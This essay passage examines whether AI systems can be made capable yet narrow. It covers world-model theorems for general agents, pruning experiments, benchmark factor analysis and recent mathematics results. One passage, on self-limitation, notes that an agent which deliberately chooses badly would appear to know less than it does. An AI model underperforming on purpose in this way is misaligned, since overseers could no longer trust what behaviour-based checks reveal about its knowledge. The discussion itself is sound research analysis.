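The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence. LeCun said they do not and, as in his paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, pointed out how bad humans are at chess. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that humans, who evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which in theory could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

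Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this matters little, because real minds have limited memory, time and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that answers yes or no to every string of ten zeros and ones must cover 1,024 cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, a number with more than 300 digits. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning is very hard to compute in the worst case, which favors systems that deal with fewer kinds of environment.

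None of this helps much with excluding domains. As with the "no free lunch" theorem, almost all of these problems are irrelevant in practice, and people already learn the subjects that developers want to exclude, such as virology and persuasion. Hassabis's conditions are more useful to developers, who can control at least the data. A mechanism that could learn persuasion from a library might need a very long time to work it out from physics.

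The premise would be false if a generally capable system couldn't learn a subject that humans can master, even with plenty of material and practice. But a weaker result would be enough for developers who want to exclude a subject. They need a system that could learn the subject from a textbook but couldn't reconstruct it without one, even with time and a reason to try.

### Do hard tasks require it?

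Ngo thought the task-based approach would achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful. He expected it to produce superhuman self-driving cars, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company seemed different to him, because a chief executive must consider the company's culture, its rivals, its government and how all of these may change over decades. Nobody can simulate all that, and there are far too few chief executives for a learning method that often needs billions of practice steps. Ngo allowed that the task-based approach might still succeed here with enormous effort, but he expected systems that generalise to succeed first. So he was arguing that generality is the easier route to such work, not that it is the only one.

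Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that systems without general intelligence can only recombine what they have learned. If you tell a language model that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and ask it for 3 plus vulpnftj, it will answer 2. It has adapted to something new, but perhaps only by fitting the word into a routine it had already learned for variables. In 2023 Ruthenis suspected that language models did everything this way, and pointed to their lack of scientific breakthroughs. That evidence is out of date, because language models now produce original mathematics. Either they have general intelligence, or valuable discoveries don't require it. But these models were trained on text about almost everything, so their success doesn't show that a narrow system could do the same.

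In the discussion of the essay, cfoster0 argued that people have repeatedly thought a task required some core of generality, only for engineers to automate it without one, and gave logic, planning, strategy games, language and art as examples. Game-playing programs and AlphaFold fit this pattern well. Language and art fit it less well, because machines became good at them mainly through broad training of the kind Ngo described. A theorem also connects competence with having a world model, although the world of a particular task may be quite small.

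Ruthenis considered a test that would train a system on what people knew up to a certain date and ask it for discoveries that came later. If the gap were short, most of the necessary work might already be in the data. If it ran from 1940 to 2020, only a genius could pass, and Ruthenis thinks an AI genius would already be dangerous. Running this test within a single field would measure breadth more directly. If a system trained only on the physics of 1940 discovered much of what followed, but learned other subjects no better than AlphaFold could, that would be strong evidence that hard tasks don't require general intelligence.

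## Does competence require a broad model of the world?

If hard tasks require a broad understanding of the world, nobody can build a system that is both capable and narrow. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach enough different goals, over enough steps, must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This seems to suggest that competence requires broad understanding, but the environment and the range of goals may both be small. Other results describe agents that do very well at one task, or a few, while knowing little about the rest of their surroundings.

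### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists meanings ranging from learned simulators to programs that generate video, and adds that a world model needn't capture every aspect of an environment. Richens and colleagues use the term more specifically, to mean a set of estimated probabilities.

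The state of a warehouse robot's environment might record where the robot is, what it is carrying and whether the lift has arrived. At each step the robot sees the state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. One such probability is the chance that the lift comes when the robot presses the button. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities, with a known limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other.

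The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and the depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot has to judge which option is more likely to work.

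The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*. For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 50% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 45% of the time. The agent isn't penalized for failures that even the best possible agent couldn't avoid. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random, but makes no assumptions about how it learned or what is inside it.

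### How accurate the model has to be

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1. At a depth of 10, the estimate could be wrong by about 0.25, which makes it a very poor guide. The maximum error falls to about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. An agent that handles long strings of sub-goals therefore needs a much better model than one that handles short ones.

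Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has a maximum error of about 0.07 at a depth of 1,000. The more reliable agent has roughly the same maximum error at a depth of 100.

Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the maximum error at a depth of 100 is about 0.005, almost five times the probability. Even at a depth of 1,000, the possible error is larger than the probability. The agent could behave as if the event never happened and still meet the required standard. A capable agent may therefore have some gaps in its knowledge, though not necessarily the gaps that developers want. A factory robot could be competent by this measure without having learned about a rare kind of accident.

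### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose you want to know how often the warehouse lift comes when the robot presses the button, but you can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. You tell it that it will have to press the button on ten separate occasions, and that its first turn commits it to one of two bets. If it turns left, it succeeds when the lift comes at most *k* times, and if it turns right, it succeeds when the lift comes more than *k* times.

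If the lift comes 30% of the time, the chance of at most two arrivals in ten is 38%, so the robot should turn right when *k* is 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it should turn left when *k* is 3. If you try each value of *k* in order and see the robot switch at 3, you can infer that the lift comes roughly three times in ten.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because either mistake would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. With a failure rate of 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is less precise. In general, for *N* presses, the switch lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of arrivals. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), and dividing by *N* turns the error in the count into an error in the probability, √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))). Each press adds two sub-goals, pressing the button and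 getting the required result, and the opening turn adds one more. The depth *n* is therefore 2*N* + 1, and substituting this gives the bound above.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole model. Richens and colleagues point out that for each probability the agent needs to be good at only a few such bets, far fewer than all possible goals. But together the bets must cover every transition in the environment. If the robot never had to do well at anything involving the lift, nobody could use this method to show that it knew how often the lift comes.

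Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random activity. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, yet the procedure still recovered fairly good models. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. However, these agents already contained an explicit model, which they used for planning, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without one would learn one.

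### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The bound is useless at a depth of 1 because it then involves dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that other methods fail at this depth too. No procedure can recover even a rough estimate of any transition probability from the behaviour of an agent that is perfect at every goal it must reach with its next action.

To see why, suppose an agent is in a room with several light switches and wants the lamp on at the next step. In one version of the room, every switch turns on the lamp 10% of the time, and in another, 90% of the time. In both versions, any switch is as good as the others. The agent may choose the same switch in both, so you can't tell from its choice which room it is in. The same is true in any environment where all actions have the same effects, because every pattern of choices is optimal there. The agent's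 behaviour is therefore always compatible with any value of P.

This gives some support to Hubinger's suggestion that a STEM system should search only for ways to achieve its immediate step. Such a system may still have a detailed model of the world, but it doesn't need one to be competent. The drawback is that people would have to do the long-range planning themselves, which is much of what they want AI systems for.

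Learning to predict only the next token can teach a language model a great deal about the world that produced the text, so this theorem should not be applied to language models on the basis that they predict one step ahead. An agent with an immediate goal needs to know only which action is best, not by how much. The pretraining penalty, however, depends on the exact probability the model gives each word. A model that gave a word 60% when it should have given it 90% would incur a higher penalty on average, even though the word would be its first choice either way.

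### Randomised agents and partial observation

Many real systems choose some of their actions at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

The procedure works for randomised agents only when their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Even below that limit, the estimates are less accurate than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With P at 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the maximum error is about 0.12 instead of about 0.07. So an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting partly at random, although its model may be somewhat worse.

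The extension to partial observation applies even to an agent for which all states look identical. The bets have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to press the lift button the required number of times, and it can win without noticing. Only its first decision matters, and to get that right it must know how likely the lift is to come.

This works because Cifuentes defines the goals by the true states of the environment. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know in less extreme cases. This is a serious gap for real systems, because developers train and test them on observable results. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick.

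Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. One can ask the agent to choose between a run of *r* arrivals and a run of *s* non-arrivals, instead of listing every way the lift might come at most three times in ten. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√*n*.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a different approach, requiring agents to do well only on average over a chosen set of tests about future observations. It also covers randomised agents and partial observation. Nayebi finds that what an agent must know depends on which tests are in the set. If the tests cover only whether the lift is more likely to come than not, an agent that thinks the chance is 60% will give the same answers as one that thinks it is 90%. Telling them apart also requires tests in which the agent chooses between betting on the lift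 and betting on a lottery with, say, a 75% chance of winning.

Nayebi's results also cover tests that fall into separate groups, such as different subjects. A low average failure rate limits how often the agent's memory can fail to distinguish situations that call for opposite, confident answers. The limit is looser for subjects that come up less often. It is 50 times looser for a subject that makes up 1% of the tests than for one that makes up half. Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity". It requires the memory to keep the distinctions each subject needs, but the network doesn't have to store them in separate places, so the result doesn't show that developers could remove one subject.

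### When a partial model is enough

The proof by Richens and colleagues requires the agent to be good at bets about everything in its environment. An agent with a single goal needs to know far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much such an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment.

They ask how much somebody who knows nothing about an environment learns from being told the best policy, a rule that gives the best action in each state. With 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. At first, each is equally likely to be the best, because swapping the labels on the actions turns one policy into another. Learning which is best therefore provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information. For *N* states and *m* actions, the answer is always *N*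 log₂ *m* bits, whatever the goal, as long as the agent prefers some states to others.

A complete description of the same environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 possible outcomes whose probabilities must add up to one. Storing them to three decimal places would take roughly 19,000 bits. The best policy for a single goal thus contains only a tiny part of this information. However, Harwood and colleagues measure only the finished policy, and an agent may have to learn more about the environment than the policy contains in order to find that policy.

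An older idea explains what a planning agent can safely ignore. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited memory should model only what makes a difference to its plans. Planning programs often judge an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the state it leads to. For a policy π and a function *v* that gives each state a value, this calculation is

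T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the next state, *r* is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the actions the policy might take and their possible results. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both.

Suppose a delivery service delivers 50% of parcels on time, 30% late and 20% to the wrong address. If a task gives a value of 10 to each on-time parcel and 0 to the rest, the average value is 5. A false model in which 50% arrive on time, none arrive late and 50% go to the wrong address also gives 5, so it is as good as the true model for this task. But if a second task gives a value of 10 only to late parcels, perhaps to estimate how many refunds to expect, the true average is 3 and the false model gives 0. Because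 the three probabilities must add up to one, only the true model gives the right answer for both tasks.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and eventually only the true one is left. By their bound, in an environment with 20 states and five actions, five suitably different policies and ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 of the model's 1,900 dimensions open. With 20 value functions, none are open. A system can therefore manage with a very incomplete model of its environment if its tasks are few or similar, but the model has less room for error as the tasks become more varied.

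A narrow model can also perform better than a broad one. If the agent doesn't have enough memory to represent everything, the model that best fits the observed events may use that memory for details irrelevant to the task, even when another model of the same size would be perfect for it. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up paper, points out that the usual ways of learning a model ignore how the agent will use it, so the agent may learn much that is irrelevant. Pretraining on internet text is an extreme case.

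### Partial models in practice

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues including Richens, proves a version of the original theorem for agents that are competent with only some of their possible actions. The model recoverable from their behaviour covers only those actions. Considering fewer actions can greatly reduce the search. If a task takes a particular sequence of five actions, an agent that considers 100 options at each step has ten billion sequences to try, while one that considers ten has 100,000.

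The idea was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the effects of actions, and in one version it first picked out the feasible actions, such as lifting a block with nothing on top of it. With three blocks, the version that considered every action never found a successful plan within the four searches it was allowed, while the restricted version finished the task in five steps on average. These figures come from only four runs of each version. More importantly, both versions used the same language model, so the restriction changed which parts of the model's knowledge the robot used without reducing what the model knew.

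Khetarpal and colleagues also identify the main risk of leaving things out. If the partial model lacks an action that the task requires, the agent will never find a solution. They deal with this by letting the agent occasionally try actions outside the model. In a system with a deliberate gap, the same remedy would let the system explore what the developer meant to leave out.

### What an agent must remember

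These results suggest that a system can ignore a subject that its tasks don't depend on. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) make this condition more precise in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They consider an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in, so it has to learn this from experience and remember it.

A delivery robot might work in two office buildings with identical entrance halls, where it must turn left to reach the lift in one and right in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot does well enough in both, its memory when it reaches the hall must differ between the two buildings. If a wrong turn loses it 0.1 units of value, and it always reaches the hall and falls short of the best possible result by at most 0.01, then the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring any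 discount for delay. But the robot needn't store a difference between the buildings if that difference never changes the best action, or if some action works well enough in both.

This is close to a formal version of Yudkowsky's basement argument, with the two buildings in place of a basement with plants and one without. The theorem also shows the limit of that argument, because the system's memory need only differ between the buildings enough for the decision. It might record that next month's electricity bill will be high without recording anything about plants. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can recover the detailed workings of an environment from an agent's memory only if the memory holds enough information to answer many additional questions about what each action would do.

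Coping with a changing environment is more demanding. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose a warning light always comes on as a pump overheats. An agent in an unchanging factory can reach its goals without knowing which of these causes the other. But if somebody might disconnect the light, the agent needs to know. Developers who want a narrow system to be robust may therefore have to let it learn more about its field than its ordinary tasks require.

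### Which positions the theorems support

People who want to confine systems to one field can accept all of these results. AlphaZero is extremely competent over long sequences of moves, and its excellent world model covers only a board and some pieces. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies only to the environment in which the goals are set. Value equivalence and the calculation by Harwood and colleagues further support this position, because they show that a system with few goals can also leave much of that environment out of its model. The difficulty is choosing an environment that stays small, which is easier for folding proteins than for driving a car or running a company.

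The results are mixed for domain exclusion. They are consistent with the basement argument that a subject is easiest to leave out when it rarely affects the system's decisions. But they also suggest that dual-use knowledge is hard to exclude, because a model that plans vaccine research over many steps must learn how the virus behaves if success depends on it.

That last point is the theorems' best support for the view that capability can't be divided. An accurate model of an environment is useful for any goal within it, including goals that nobody trained the agent to pursue. Richens and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models show abilities their developers didn't plan. Within one environment, then, it would be hard to build a system that is competent at a wide range of good purposes but lacks the knowledge needed for bad ones. This is a much weaker claim than Ruthenis's,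 which is that a system able to engineer nanotechnology could also learn to deceive people. To support Ruthenis's claim, one would need to show that the engineering tasks depend on how people think, or that a system that has mastered one environment can easily master another.

These results give the least support to self-limitation, in which an agent declines to model part of its environment. The agent could do this, but it would have to accept doing worse at any long-range goal that depended on that part. Overseers couldn't confirm the limit with the procedure for recovering a model from behaviour, because the procedure can show only what an agent knows, not what it doesn't. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have learned a good model and still perform badly, for instance because it makes planning mistakes, and their procedure would then underestimate its knowledge. An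 agent that deliberately chose badly would also appear to know less than it does.

All of these theorems describe the minimum that a competent agent must know. Training can teach a system far more than that, so a developer who wants a narrow system also has to worry about the excess.

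## Does strength in one field need training in many?

A finished system may need only a small model of the world, but it might have to train on much more to become good at its job. AlphaZero learned chess from chess alone. If a network can't learn some other skills in isolation, a developer who wants a narrow system with one of those skills will first have to build a broad one. Today the best systems at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking, and it isn't obvious whether they need that knowledge. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found an artificial skill that small networks learned only with broader training. They also tried to cut broad networks down to a single skill.

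### Learning the parts first

The task is to work out parity, meaning whether a count is even or odd. A network receives a string of zeros and ones, and a few "control bits" at the front determine which of the remaining "task bits" matter. Suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and six task bits. When only A is on, the answer is whether positions 1 and 4 contain an even or odd number of ones. When only B is on, positions 2 and 6 matter, and when both are on, all four positions do. For the task bits 101101, the answer is "even" for A, "odd" for B and "odd" for both. The network has to learn which positions belong to which control bit using only examples labeled with the right answers.

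Michaud and colleagues used four control bits and 64 task bits, and assigned four of the task bits to each control bit. With one control bit on, the network has to find the parity of that bit's four task bits. With all four on, it has to find the parity of all 16 assigned bits, which they call a composite task. They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 of them learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

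Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets only half of its answers right, since the last bit can reverse any of them. Training therefore gets very little signal until the network has found all 16, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with only 635,376 ways to choose the four in a simple task. A network that has learned the four simple tasks can get the composite answer by counting how many of the four results are odd.

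Michaud and colleagues think one layer of the networks probably worked out the simple answers and the next combined them. Networks with only one layer between input and output learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to give the network as many weights as the deeper ones didn't help. But even these shallow networks did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the simple tasks seem to help in some other way too.

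The extra training was broad only in a limited sense, because every simple task was part of the hard one. This gives the developer of a chemistry system a reason to include arithmetic and some physics, but not gossip or tax law. But nobody has a complete list of the parts of a skill like medical research, and the easiest way to include them all is to train on everything. It is also unclear how many skills need this kind of extra training. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train narrow systems in many fields using only data from that field. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to read a huge body of text.

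### Why a skill is hard to cut out

If some skills require broad training, a developer could train a network broadly and then remove what the job doesn't need. The simplest way is pruning, which deletes neurons (the units that make up each layer) or other parts of the network. Removing unneeded skills this way would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether pruning could make a network keep one skill and lose another. They trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and one composite task, and tried to keep the first composite task and remove the second. They measured how much worse the network did at the first task without each neuron, then deleted the neurons that mattered least. Accuracy on the first task soon fell, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That is too little training to learn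 the task from scratch, so much of the original mechanism must have survived. But further training could often restore part of the second task too, even after they had deleted as many neurons as the first task could spare. The results varied a lot between networks with different random starting weights, and in some of them pruning removed the second task completely.

Ordinary training rewards a network for right answers, regardless of where in the network each skill is. Suppose one skill raises the activity of two neurons by 1 each, while another raises the first neuron by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The network can detect the first skill by adding the two activities and the second by subtracting them. If you delete the second neuron, both signals remain at half strength, and a little retraining may make either usable again. A network that represents more features than it has neurons can't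 give each feature its own neuron, so it may have to use arrangements like this.

A sparsity penalty changes what training rewards. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first composite task only, and added this to its usual penalty for wrong answers:

λ Σ_g √( Σ_{i in g} θ_i² )

Each group *g* contains the weights θ going into and out of one neuron, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. With λ = 1, two weights of 3 and 4 add √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different ones. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by collecting the useful weights in a few neurons and shrinking the rest to zero. Weights that serve only the unwanted task also shrink, because they still add to the penalty but no longer reduce the error on the training data.

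After 10,000 steps of this, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the first task, and they couldn't recover the second task at any level of pruning. This is a good result for a small network, but they tried only brief retraining to recover the task. Longer retraining that also included the simple tasks might have succeeded.

### Making small models from large ones

Michaud and colleagues then tried more realistic tasks, starting with recognising handwritten even digits. Their original network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7% of all digits. They looked for the smallest network that could recognise 97% of the even ones. They tried pruning the original network, training a small one from scratch, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities that a large one gives to each answer. Pruning needed less data than the other methods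 to produce a network of a given size. It was also the only method that consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting the text of files in the programming language Python. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and trained what remained on Python files. They also trained new models of nine sizes from scratch, and distilled others from a larger Llama model. For any given model size and amount of data, pruning worked much better than either alternative. In one case they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After about 5,400 more training steps, the smaller model predicted Python as well as the original had. The sparsity penalty was less useful here than in the parity networks, since deleting neurons and retraining seemed more efficient.

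But it hardly mattered which neurons they deleted. A model that lost random neurons recovered about as well as one that lost the neurons least relevant to Python. If the model had some neurons for Python and others for everything else, deleting the least relevant ones should have worked better.

This comparison shows how to get a good small Python model with little further training when a general model already exists, but it doesn't show that the general model was necessary. The pruned models had the benefit of Llama's original training, which the new models lacked. A fairer test would give a Python-only model the same total amount of training. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these models on anything outside the narrow task. The pruned models were smaller, but they may still have retained a good deal of knowledge about other subjects, and that knowledge is what matters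 for safety.

Ruthenis and the critics disagree about whether a general model works by a single algorithm or by many separate mechanisms. If the mechanisms are separate, developers should in principle be able to move the ones they need into a smaller model.

### One factor behind many scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which looks at first like evidence for a single algorithm. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and he proposed that a general intelligence lay behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics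 and coding, agreed nearly as well (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

Factor analysis and a closely related method, principal component analysis, measure how much of this pattern a single number could explain. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with all the columns adjusted to the same scale. The method gives each model one overall score and predicts the whole table from those scores as accurately as possible. If the predictions are good, one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. For *K* benchmarks that all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share of the variation it accounts for is

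(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With 12 unrelated benchmarks the share would be only 8%, but with correlations of 0.79 it would be 81%.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu (2026) compared the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, using a leaderboard from July 2026. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons before answering.) Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The benchmarks included academic questions and simulations of paid work, but the simulations did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar share, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its scores come from the same leaderboard operator.

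Much of this factor may be progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations. Zhu found that release date alone could account for about half of the variation in the general factor. He then subtracted the score expected from each model's release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 percentage points.

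A single average score also leaves out some information. Zhu hid each of the four paid-work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared when he used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

The general factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, on four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for long chains of reasoning appeared. The later group contained only four models, so this is very weak evidence.

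### Correlation between models and separation within one

Even a very strong general factor wouldn't prove that abilities are inseparable inside a model. Krakauer recalls Godfrey Thomson's 1916 objection to Spearman that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 60 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A statistician would find a general factor, even though removing any one skill would leave the other 99 unchanged.

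AI companies also have commercial reasons to improve many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a company could build a narrower model by doing less of the work.

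Leaderboards also leave out the systems that would be the best evidence that strength in one field can be separated from breadth. Zhu included only models with scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks. That rule suits his purpose, but it excludes systems like AlphaFold, so his analysis describes how abilities vary among models meant to be general.

Epoch AI did find a little evidence for the contingent world. In its own data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation, and a much smaller second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents but worse at vision and, apparently, mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, but this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat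 it as strong evidence.

The deep world might still allow domain exclusion. A brilliant student who has never studied Russian will fail a Russian exam, however strongly marks in other subjects correlate. What would matter then is how quickly the student could learn Russian, and exam results from people who all took the same courses don't show that.

### Uneven abilities

A general factor describes differences between models, so one model's own abilities can still differ greatly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* quotes him contrasting it with people, whose abilities he thinks improve together from birth to adulthood. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports an example from Stanford's AI Index for 2026. A version of Google's Gemini performed at gold-medal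 level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, but the top model on a test of reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

The unevenness is just as clear within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without help, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more of the company's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments used to train or test models.

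These figures measure success only at the tasks researchers chose to delegate, which may have been harder in some categories than in others. Success at tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, but OpenAI warned that its staff may have begun to delegate different work.

An agent that fails three-quarters of its server-code tasks may still understand a great deal about servers, as Mythos 5 did about law. Uneven scores are much stronger evidence that a model can have one ability without another than that it doesn't understand a given subject.

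Some gaps also close very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In July 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, scored 7.8%, up from 0.43% for its predecessor, released three months earlier, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. People reliably scored above 90%. GPT-5.6 was already good at research mathematics, so strength in mathematics had not given it this ability. But in September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Developers wanted to close this gap, so its closing is little evidence of whether they could keep one open on purpose.

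### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of general systems overtaking specialised ones. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later an experimental OpenAI language model solved five, a gold-medal level result. One of OpenAI's researchers said it had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The same reinforcement learning system had also produced a general agent and a program that nearly won a coding contest. Even DeepMind's specialised systems were less narrow than AlphaZero, because they combined a pretrained language model with search.

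General models then moved on to research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI solved the ten problems in August 2026 with an internal version of Astra, which the company described as its next major model. Astra is clearly broad. When OpenAI released it in September as GPT-6 Astra, the company promoted it for software, operating computers, scientific research and legal work as well as mathematics.

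Less is known about the model behind OpenAI's next results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model settled a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. The model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and OpenAI had begun training it on 28 August. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 copies working at once, which exchanged messages, ran code and read from a stored copy of the internet. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems or groups of related problems. A single model had tried about 4,000 problems to produce them, mostly with one prompt per problem. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi presumes that this was the Navier–Stokes model.

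The model was very probably a general one. It worked from instructions in ordinary language and wrote up its own arguments, and OpenAI said it had done unprecedentedly well on benchmarks "including mathematics", which implies there were others. *Slopocalypse*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, describes it as the next version of Astra. But this evidence doesn't show how much mathematics it practised after pretraining, and OpenAI's September announcement gives no breakdown of its training. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* had raised the same difficulty about an earlier OpenAI discovery, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had fine-tuned or otherwise specialised the model that made it.

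Extra training in mathematics would not be surprising, because answers are right or wrong, so a computer can check them and reward the right ones in enormous numbers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the rapid progress partly to companies using mathematics to train their models. A broad model with a great deal of practice in one subject is close to the mixture of general and specialised training that Aguirre suggested.

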